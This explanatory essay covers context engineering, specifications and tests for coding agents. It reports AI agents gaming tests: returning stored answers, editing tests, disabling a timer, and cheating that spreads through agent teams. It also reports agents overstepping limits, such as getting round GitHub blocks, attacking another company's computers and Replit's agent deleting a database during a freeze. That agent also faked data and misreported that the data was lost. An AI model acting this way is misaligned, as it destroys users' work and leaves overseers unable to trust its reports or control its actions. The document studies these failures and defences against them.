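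The model reads files by writing tool calls, such as a command to search the dependencies for a certain word. The harness, the software around the model, runs the command and adds the output to the context. Anthropic calls this "just in time" retrieval. Many applications instead search a collection of documents before the model starts and put the most relevant passages into the first request sent to it.

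The harness then sends everything again, because the model keeps nothing between requests. *A Diary It Rereads Every Time* (Bryson, 2026) compares the context to a diary that somebody hands the model with each request, and that the model must read in full before it writes anything.

When Willison came back, the agent was opening browser windows, although nobody had told it to use a browser. One of its commands opened a test page in Safari, waited four seconds and ran a short script to find that window on the screen. An agent collects much of its own context this way. If the starting material is 15,000 tokens, including about 15 for the programmer's own sentence, and each tool result adds 5,000, the model reads 115,000 tokens per request after 20 tool calls.

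On long jobs, the context window fills up. An agent can save notes to a file and read them later, which is most of what practitioners mean by an agent's memory. When Anthropic had Claude play Pokémon, Claude kept tallies over thousands of steps and drew maps of the places it had explored. An agent can also hand a subtask to a second agent with an empty window. The second agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

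The third method is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Claude Code keeps the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Some users already did this by hand. Willison (2025) quoted a commenter on the forum Hacker News who regularly summarised a session and gave the summary to a fresh one, because models "poison their own context". A summary can lose things, including an instruction the user gave hours earlier.

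### Four ways a context goes wrong

In *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025), Drew Breunig, a writer and co-founder of an AI startup, sorted the failures of long contexts into four kinds. He published the list in the same month as Lütke's and Karpathy's posts, and called the timing "just a happy coincidence" (Conffab, *Prompts vs. Context*, 2025). Merton's account of multiple discoveries makes such a coincidence plausible. Breunig's evidence came from a lab's technical report and tests of model performance, not from alignment research.

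**Context poisoning** happens when an error gets into the context and the model keeps referring back to it. Breunig took the term from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes the model playing an old Pokémon game. A thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink. In the original game lemonade works, but the 2004 remakes require an item called TEA. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing the original, where no such item exists, and spent "many, many hours" looking for the tea or trying to give it to the guard.

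Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, calls this a favourite example of poisoning, but the context was only part of the problem. The false belief came from the model's training, which had mixed up two versions of the game, and goal-setting then turned the belief into a fixation. Google's engineers use "context poisoning" more narrowly, for cases where false information has spread through many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. For a second run, they used the context to correct the fault in training by telling the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game.

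In Christiano's terms, a model that hunts for the tea is mistaken but still aligned, because it is trying to finish the game. Memory also has a drawback here, since the kind of notes that preserved Claude's tallies would also have preserved a false goal.

**Context distraction** happens when the context grows so long that the model relies on it too heavily and neglects what it learned in training. Gemini's window held more than a million tokens, but when the context grew well beyond 100,000, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The engineers called this observation anecdotal. Breunig also cites a Databricks study in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B began to give fewer correct answers at around 32,000 tokens.

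**Context confusion** happens when irrelevant material in the context affects the answer. Breunig cites an experiment in which a compressed version of a small Llama model failed a query when given descriptions of 46 tools but succeeded when given 19, though all 46 fit easily in its context window. Breunig turns off the memory feature in chatbots for a similar reason, because it mixes notes about work with notes about a project with a child.

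**Context clash** happens when parts of the context contradict each other. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce split complete test questions across several messages, as users do when they add details along the way. Scores fell by an average of 39 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The models had tried to answer too early, and their wrong attempts stayed in the conversation and influenced the final answer.

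These categories overlap. Breunig lists the split questions under clash but explains the result as confusion. A wrong answer that a model keeps relying on also fits the definition of poisoning. The categories are still useful because the problems they describe need different fixes. Compaction shortens a distracting history, but it doesn't help with poisoning if the summary repeats the error. Removing unnecessary tools reduces confusion but leaves contradictory instructions in place.

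### What better models have fixed

Newer models need less of this work. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had cut more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that older models needed strict rules, repeated instructions and examples of how to use each tool.

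One of the old rules was that Claude should write no comments in code by default, and never a comment longer than one short line. This was wrong for users who wanted more documentation and for some very complex code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models often wrote incorrect comments. In the new prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to match the naming and amount of commenting in the surrounding code.

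Anthropic also found conflicting instructions in its own staff's use of Claude Code. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", since the system prompt, the saved instructions and the user's message all contribute to the context. The newest models can generally infer what the user meant, but this takes more reasoning.

Anthropic originally wrote strong rules to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. Such accidents are rare, so evaluations on ordinary coding tasks could show no loss even if the accidents had become somewhat more common.

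Breunig argued in October 2026 that better models will not end the problem. Larger context windows have more room for errors and contradictions, although many developers had hoped, when windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million, to put everything into the context and let the model sort it out. Breunig's more basic reason is that people are intelligent and still struggle to give each other clear instructions.

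The four failures also persist. QCon San Francisco's *Avoiding Prompt Debt & Other Context Failures* (2026), a summary of Breunig's talk that November, describes how a deliberately simple bug-fixing agent can fail in each of the four ways. "Prompt debt" builds up when developers patch every problem with another line of instructions, until the prompt suits only an ageing model. Claude Code's old system prompt seems to have been an example.

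Price also affects how much developers care about context. Willison (2026) quotes Breunig as recalling that spending much time on context once felt silly, because a new model would soon "paper over most of your problems" at the same price or less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was so expensive that developers began to think about which model to use for which work.

Models can now do some of the context engineering themselves. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Cabral (2026) let models decide when to compact their history and what to include. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 scored 56 per cent on a document research test when it managed its own compaction, compared with 21 per cent when the harness did. Models differed widely in how often and how aggressively they compacted. A model that manages its own compaction also influences which of its user's instructions it will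 still have later, so the developer loses some control as accuracy improves.

### Missing information or a different aim

In late November 2026, several programmers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine learning projects. Anthropic denied training it to do so, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) considered the accusations unsubstantiated and suggested a cause in the model's context.

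Users dislike it when a model checks in too often, so labs train models to proceed without asking. The models then fill gaps in their instructions with defaults. In some unusual experiments, Breunig found that an offhand remark could lead Claude to silently change many variables in the next run. Written instructions to hold variables fixed and try one change at a time largely solved the problem. Breunig saw similar behaviour in other companies' models, and even in models with their guardrails removed, so a hidden safeguard is a less likely explanation.

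Context engineering handles this kind of failure well. Claude lacked a rule that an experimenter would take for granted, and mostly followed it once told. Research on outer alignment usually concerns the objective that shapes a model in training. But no training objective can include one programmer's plans for one experiment, so people have to supply part of the specification when they use the model, and context engineering is largely about doing that.

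Context engineering does not address the case where a model understands the request but pursues something else. The models that METR caught editing tests had clear instructions, so they probably did not lack information. Anthropic's change from rules to judgement makes this limitation more important. An instruction to match the surrounding code works only if the model is trying to do what the programmer wants, which is what Christiano calls alignment. Developers depend more on alignment in this sense when they write down less.

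The two kinds of failure can look the same from outside. One way to tell them apart is to keep the task constant and change a fact that should not affect the quality of the work. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code got the same programming tasks in three versions. The first gave only the task, the second added that the code would become training data for a new AI model, and the third also said that no human would review it. If Claude did worse work in the second and third versions, missing instructions would be a poor explanation.

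On a task to speed up code for graphics processors, quality initially fell by 25 per cent, but a larger rerun found a smaller, statistically inconclusive drop. The increase in cost was more consistent. On a bug-fixing task, Claude took an average of 5.7 turns instead of 4.8 and found the same fix every time. It may simply have checked its work more carefully. The results are too weak to support the accusation of sabotage or rule it out.

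Practitioners can also ask the model why it did something. Breunig recommends this for finding a stray remark hundreds of lines back, but warns against treating the answer as evidence, because a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even when it has made a good choice.

Sometimes the provider wants something different from the user. Breunig quotes Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, in which the company announced safeguards against some AI research that would "not be visible to the user" and could work by modifying the prompt. Anthropic could then have secretly rewritten a context that a developer had engineered. It abandoned the plan after researchers criticised it. Anthropic openly limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, and a better context is unlikely to restore them.

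### One model, two medical assistants

If behaviour depends on context, a test of the model alone cannot show how a product built on it will behave. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express this as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *B* is the behaviour of the deployed system and *M* is the trained model. *S* is the scaffolding, which includes the prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and user interface. *C* is the deployment context, meaning the users, the subject area and the arrangements for oversight. The text in a model's context window therefore belongs mostly to *S*, despite the name. Context engineers change *S*, while much alignment training changes *M*.

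The argument rests on a thought experiment about two medical assistants that use the same model. One returns the model's first answer to any question, such as one about a drug interaction. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Any test of the model alone would give both assistants the same score, even though they behave differently. Knowing *M* is enough to predict *B* only if *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

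The logic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much *S* matters in practice or whether existing tests already account for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues did one study on each question.

The first was an audit of 16 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Two trained coders from outside the team scored each benchmark on eight properties, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. None of the benchmarks measured whether a system helps its user verify an answer, for instance by stating its uncertainty or citing evidence. Only τ-bench scored above 0 for measuring the user's control over how a model does its work, and it scored 1.

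The audit defined verification strictly. One coder gave the benchmark HELM a point for its explanation metrics, but the final score was 0 because these metrics help researchers, not users. The audit shows that many prominent benchmarks leave verification out, but it cannot show that nobody measures it, because the team chose which benchmarks to include.

Benchmarks built from realistic data still scored low. Chatbot Arena, which collects conversations with real users, scored 4 out of a possible 16 points. Arena-Hard, which uses a filtered set of Chatbot Arena questions, scored 1.

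The second study tested three models with four system prompts. One prompt set up a plain chatbot, and the others told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, or to help the user verify the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, which made 180 transcripts. Twelve of the 15 questions left out something important. The coders did not see which prompt had produced which transcript. On the 12 incomplete questions, the average scores for help with verification, from 0 to 2, were:

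| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions but left GPT-4o's average unchanged. A developer who switched from Claude to GPT-4o after testing the prompt would have lost the benefit, even with the same context. Llama did best as a plain chatbot, though the differences in its scores could be due to chance.

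The test covered only part of the formula. It varied only the system prompt, leaving out memory, retrieval and tools, and it had no real users. The coders also scored the models on things the prompt had instructed them to include, such as assumptions and ways to check the answer, so the result mainly shows that Claude followed this instruction and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer OpenAI models may follow the instruction too. Single examples can also mislead. In a separate illustration by Vishwarupe and colleagues, GPT-4o responds to the verification prompt with its level of confidence, its assumptions and a suggested blood test, which is much better than its average response in the study.

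Practitioners might object that they already test *S* and *C* together whenever they run an A/B test on a live product. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, delays and completed tasks measure whether the system meets the company's goals, not whether users can check what it tells them. For example, a bug at Bing increased revenue while making the search results worse.

### Concepts without a research equivalent

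Vishwarupe and colleagues also matched their eight properties with concepts from research on AI safety:

| Property of the interaction | Closest research concept |
|---|---|
| Clarifying an incomplete request | Outer alignment, specification gaming |
| Letting the user steer the process | Debate, process-based oversight |
| Helping the user to verify the answer | Scalable oversight |
| Keeping track of information over many turns | None |
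| Establishing a shared understanding | None |
| Sharing the work of correcting mistakes | Keeping to values under correction |
| Adapting to a particular user | User-specific alignment, preference learning |
| Fitting into rules, review and accountability | Sociotechnical safety, governance-aware evaluation |

Verification corresponds closely to scalable oversight, because people cannot supervise work they cannot check. Clarification corresponds more loosely to outer alignment, because a model that asks good questions can make up for an incomplete request but does not repair a bad training objective. Vishwarupe and colleagues also suggest that clarification, verification and shared correction together defend against reward hacking. Clarification would do little about a coding agent that understands the task and edits the tests anyway. Verification could help more, because an agent that has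 to show what it changed is easier to catch.

The two properties without an equivalent are evidence that people who study systems in use can add concepts that alignment research lacks. The evidence is modest, because one team drew up the table and took its properties mainly from research on how people interact with computers, not from vendors. Researchers also study related problems, such as hallucination and consistency over long tasks. But practitioners ran into both gaps on their own. Microsoft and Salesforce tested whether models could keep track of information over many turns by splitting questions across several messages. The variables that changed silently in Breunig's experiments were a failure of shared understanding. Breunig assumed that anything unmentioned would stay fixed, while Claude treated passing remarks as instructions, and the mismatch came to light only after the experiments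 had run.

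## Specifications and tests for coding agents (2025 to 2026)

Breunig largely stopped Claude's silent changes by writing down what should stay fixed. In 2025 several companies began to offer the same remedy for whole programs under the name spec-driven development. They told programmers to write a specification, a document describing what the software should do, before an agent wrote any code.

It was a reaction to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in conversational English and an AI assistant does most of the programming. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025) reports that on 14 July Amazon's cloud division released a preview of Kiro, a programming environment built around specifications. GitHub followed in September with a free toolkit called Spec Kit.

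GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes the common complaint that vibe coding produces code that looks right but doesn't quite work. GitHub blames the instructions, not the agent's ability. A request such as "add photo sharing to my app" leaves the model to guess at what may be thousands of unstated requirements, and the programmer often discovers the wrong guesses late. Kjetil J.D.'s account of "session drift" also blames how people set the task.

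### Keeping the prompt

Sean Grove of OpenAI made a broader case for specifications in *The New Code* (Grove, 2025), a talk at a conference for AI engineers. Grove pointed out that people who vibe code keep the generated program and throw away the prompt, and compared this to keeping a compiled program and discarding the source code. Grove called a program a "lossy projection" of what its makers intended, because a reader can see what it does but often can't recover why. Grove therefore wanted teams to keep the specification and generate everything else from it, including the documentation.

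Grove's main example was the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Each clause has an identifier that leads to a file of difficult prompts for testing that clause. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users to an extreme degree. The rule did not prevent the mistake, but people outside the company could tell from it that the flattery was a bug and not a new policy. OpenAI withdrew the update.

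A specification can also become a training objective. In deliberative alignment, a model answers difficult prompts, a second model grades each answer against the written policy, and training reinforces the answers with high grades. This brings back the problem of outer alignment, because the grader can reward an answer that only appears to follow the policy.

In the transcript published as Coconote's *Importance of Specifications in AI Development*, Grove tells the audience that he works "specifically in alignment research". The talk is better described as an alignment researcher bringing an idea to practitioners than as an outsider rediscovering this problem.

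### From a request to a test

The Kiro launch post by Swaminathan and Singh, in *Introducing Kiro*, follows one request through the whole process. A programmer who runs an online shop for crafts types "Add a review system for products". Kiro expands this into short descriptions of what users need, with precise conditions for each. It then writes a technical design and a list of tasks, and links each task to a requirement. The tasks include tests. For one part of such a feature, the sequence might be:

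| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Shoppers can learn what earlier buyers thought of an item |
| Specification | When a customer who has bought the item submits a rating from 1 to 5, the site publishes it |
| Plan | Store reviews in a new database table, linked to orders |
| Task | Write a function that checks for a past order |
| Code | The function itself |
| Test | Someone without an order submits a rating, and the site rejects it |

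Spec Kit uses similar stages, and its users approve each one before the next begins. The agent writes most of the documents, so the programmer's main job is to check them. Checking matters because an early mistake carries into the later stages. If the specification wrongly excludes people who received the item as a gift, the agent will write code that rejects them and a test that confirms the rejection.

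Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl and found that the term "spec-driven development" covered quite different practices. Some teams write a specification for one task and then abandon it. Others keep it and update it as the feature changes. In the most ambitious version, which Tessl was exploring, people edit only the specification, never the code.

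Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive documents that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. The documents did not guarantee control over the agent either. In one case, the agent read notes describing existing parts of the program, mistook them for a new specification and built those parts again. In another, it took a general principle much too far. Tessl generated different code from the same specification on different runs.

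These were one experienced engineer's short trials of early products, and newer models probably follow long documents better. The tools have since spread, and Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Spec Kit Takes Off as Antidote to Piecemeal Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Spec Kit worked with more than 30 coding agents by May 2026. But Böckeler's comparison with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate programs from descriptions, still applies. Those descriptions were rigid, but software could check them for gaps and contradictions, which is much harder to do with ordinary English, a more flexible language.

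### The lift and its controller

Software engineers studied the gap between what people want and what they specify long before coding agents existed. In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", on the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for. In Zave's summary of the paper's view of requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". Customers want something to be true in the world, and the program is a means to that.

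Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement *R* is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the environment. An environment assertion *E* is something that is true there whatever the program does. A specification *S* says what the program must do at its boundary with the environment, using only events that the program can detect or cause. The specification is adequate if

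*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that *R* follows logically from *E* and *S* together.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the program can only read sensors and control the motor. The specification might therefore be to switch off the motor when the floor's sensor turns on. This works because the sensor turns on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car comes to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor.

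Now suppose the brake wears out and the car rises 12 inches after the motor stops. It ends up 3.75 inches above the floor, although the program still does exactly what *S* requires. Jackson warned of such cases, in which the software satisfies its specification but the results "may be disastrous".

The craft shop could fail in the same way. Its owner wants ratings that reflect the opinions of many buyers, and the specification allows one rating per account. This works only if each buyer has one account. If a seller opens 50 accounts and buys a cheap item with each, the program will follow the specification and publish 50 ratings from the same person.

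Outer alignment is closely related to this idea, because it also concerns what happens when a system meets its stated objective perfectly. The research concept adds an optimiser that searches for ways to meet the objective. A lift controller does not search for unusual ways to satisfy *S*, and it cannot wear out the brake to make *S* easier to satisfy. A coding agent can sometimes change the facts its programmer relied on. For example, *E* includes the programmer's assumption that the tests will stay as they are, and an agent with permission to edit the test files can make that assumption false. Jackson's framework can account for this, since *E* must describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, but the machines in the paper's examples do not seek out such changes.

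The older work weakens any claim that the vendors discovered the gap themselves. Kiro writes its conditions in a format called the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, so its makers were drawing on requirements engineering, an older discipline, whether or not they had read Zave and Jackson. The 1997 definitions are also still taught, as the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* shows.

It is less clear that alignment researchers got the idea from the same place. *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, by Kaindl and Ferdigg, explicitly connects the two fields, but it approaches AI safety from requirements engineering. It shows that the fields have similar problems, not that the researchers who named outer alignment had read Jackson.

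### A sorting function that does not sort

Suppose a programmer runs a website for race results and wants the fastest runner listed first. The programmer asks an agent for a function that sorts any list of finishing times in ascending order, and supplies three tests:

- 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3
- 5, 4 should become 4, 5
- 7 should stay 7

The agent writes a function that returns stored answers for these three lists and returns any other list unchanged. All three tests pass, but when the website sends the function 9, 8, it returns 9, 8, and the slower runner appears first.

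Whether the specification or the agent is at fault depends on what the programmer supplied:

| What the programmer supplied | What the agent wrote | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A request to sort in descending order, by mistake | A correct descending sort | Poor specification |
| Only the three tests, with an instruction to make them pass | Stored answers | Poor specification, and specification gaming |
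| A request to sort any list in ascending order, with the three tests | Stored answers | Specification gaming, which the weak tests failed to catch |
| The same request, but some times are in minutes and others in seconds | A correct ascending sort | A false assumption about the data |

An agent given only the tests did what the programmer literally asked. This still counts as specification gaming under Krakovna's definition, which is about the outcome and does not require the agent to know what the programmer intended. When the agent had the full request, it satisfied the tests but ignored the purpose the programmer had clearly stated, so a clearer request would not have helped much.

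Better tests would have helped. Instead of listing examples, the programmer can state properties that must hold for every input. A first attempt might be that the output is always in ascending order, but a function that returns an empty list every time has this property. If the output must also be as long as the input, a function can return a list of zeros. What the programmer needs is that, for every input *x* and output *y*,

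*yᵢ* ≤ *yᵢ*₊₁ for every *i*, and *y* is a rearrangement of *x*.

A tutorial from MoonBit, a programming language project, gives a similar warning about testing a function that reverses a list. A function that merely copies the list would pass two sensible-looking checks: that the length stays the same, and that applying the function twice gives back the original list.

Kiro now automates this kind of testing. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* explains how the tool turns written requirements into properties and checks them on many generated inputs. Random lists would expose the stored answers almost at once, provided the agent could not change the test or detect that it was being tested.

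### How often agents game tests

Coding agents have returned stored answers instead of computing them. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's code searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it appeared to take almost no time.

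METR found such cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of harder AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, or about 30 per cent of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggested that cheating may be more common on RE-Bench because the model can see the whole scoring function, but the two sets also differ in difficulty and in the software around the model.

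When METR asked o3 whether its plan to take the stored answer followed the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also tried adding warnings to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for MIRI, reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
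|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the kind of solution the designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the work would support Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the differences between the rows could be due to chance. None of the warnings came close to solving the problem, so missing information is a poor explanation for it in this task.

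Researchers have to decide what counts as cheating, and METR had to review suspicious runs by hand. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided much of this work by changing the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written description. In one problem, the correct count was 2, but the changed test expected 3. Any program that passed had to violate the description, so the pass rate measured how often models cheated.

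OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from large existing codebases when one expected value in the tests was wrong, but on only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained problems with the same kind of change. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that returned special answers for particular test inputs, as in the sorting example, or redefined what it meant for two values to be equal.

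The team then measured which precautions helped, using tasks whose tests contradicted each other:

| Precaution | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt | Large codebases | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt | Large codebases | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a human | Large codebases | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
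| Option to stop and call a human | Large codebases | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, while METR's warnings only told o3 what not to do. This difference may be part of why the strict prompt worked so much better, though the tasks also differed. The option to call a human supports this explanation, because it also gives an agent that cannot succeed honestly something else to do. However, that option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

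Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made models worse at ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss, but they could still recognise the test inputs and return special answers for them.

These rates come from tasks that models cannot pass honestly, so they are higher than the rate at which agents cheat in everyday work. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce, which searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that misreported success or weakened checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of one set of transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

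The problem persists in newer models. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark. According to Rogero, the audit classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as cases of finding a known answer rather than working one out.

### Cheating that spreads

Programmers increasingly run agents in teams whose members can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads through such teams, using 17 experiments whose designs were fixed in advance. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, but they were instructed not to write code just to pass it.

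When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of accepted and rejected code, 133 of 408 agents, or 33 per cent, cheated in the first round. The record was still empty, so they could not have copied anyone. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which promised acceptance for any code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

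Examples had an even larger effect. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only legitimate work. In another experiment, a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over successive rounds after Vaid planted one violation. Warnings from agents that followed the rules limited its spread.

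Results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. Most of the experiments began with a violation that Vaid had planted, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

A Google DeepMind experiment shows a similar spread without a planted violation. Import AI (2026) reports that 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared knowledge library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure.

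Agents that learn from a shared record do not fail independently, just as two guardrails with the same blind spots do not. Agreement among several such agents is therefore less reassuring to a programmer.

### Revising a specification and exploiting it

Practitioners expect specifications to be incomplete and plan to revise them. GitHub calls them "living" documents. When the result is wrong, the programmer updates the specification and lets the agent regenerate the rest. This attitude is older than AI agents. Berry (1997) quotes a 1994 talk in which Jackson said that the two things known about requirements are that they will change and that they will be misunderstood.

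Revision sometimes means changing a test. When a property test fails, Kiro reduces the failing input to the smallest example that still fails, to make the cause easier to see. It can then correct the code or let the user choose whether to fix the specification, the code or the test. An agent that quietly edits a test may make the same change, but that is an exploit rather than a revision because the person who set the task doesn't know about the change and hasn't agreed to it.

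Alignment researchers worry that a capable optimiser will keep finding gaps in each new revision of a specification. Rogero describes agents doing this in tests by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. When the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests.

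The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites one benchmark on which they cheated less and two comparisons in which they generally cheated more, though each comparison had one company's models as an exception. More capable models do find more elaborate exploits, so programmers cannot assume that future failures will be as easy to spot as past ones.

Revision works only if someone notices the failure. A programmer who reads the sorting function will see the stored answers and can fix the tests in a minute. METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 relatively benign because the models' output openly described it and the programs usually failed in obvious ways. But Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short problems and only 42 to 65 per cent in large codebases, where a programmer is also least able to read all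 the code.

If developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR recommends using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them. This is close to what practitioners do when they revise a specification, and it avoids teaching the model to hide its cheating. The practitioner approach is therefore sound for programs that people inspect and can easily correct, but much weaker when people accept work solely because it passes the tests.

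### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can remove one weakness of tests because it covers every input in its scope, not just those somebody tried. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

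One of the proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, when run as a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not show that they always give the right answer, which would need a separate proof.

The same applies to the sorting function. A proof that its output is always in ascending order would not rule out a function that always returns an empty list. Proving that the output is also a rearrangement of the input would rule out both the empty list and the stored answers.

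Experts leave such gaps too. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing* reports that random testing found missing conditions in about 10 per cent of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks for verified programs. Even a complete specification covers only the program's side of Jackson's formula. An engineer could prove that the lift controller always switches off the motor when the sensor turns on, but if the brake were worn, the car would still stop above the floor.

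## Hallucination, drift, rogue agent and other words for misbehaviour (2023 to 2026)

Practitioners have no settled word for an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. They may call it a hallucination, drift, excessive agency or a rogue agent, and each term implies a different cause. Most of these terms could describe a single incident in July 2025, when a coding agent deleted a customer's database.

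### The Replit case

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds programs from requests in ordinary English. On 17 July, three and a half days into his latest project, he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

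The next day, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and was lying about a test. The agent then deleted his database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune reports that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission, had "panicked" in response to empty query results, and had "destroyed months of work in seconds." It also told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database, but Lemkin found that it could and recovered his data.

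On 20 July the agent broke a code freeze again, which Lemkin said happened in the first talk of the day. He also said that he had found a database of 4,000 fictional people, and that he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating the agent's development database from the live one. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

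Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack notes that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that Replit's documentation already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. Later retellings added errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated incident record, mentions permanent data loss and claims that the agent fabricated data to hide the deletion. But the data was recovered, and The Register places Lemkin's first complaint about fake data before the deletion.

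### Errors and gradual changes

A model hallucinates when it presents incorrect information as true, as the agent did when it claimed that a rollback was impossible. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites the objection that "hallucination" may suggest a model has experiences and perceives things. But the word at least implies an honest error, which can be corrected by checking what the model writes against a reliable source. In this case, the documentation would have been enough.

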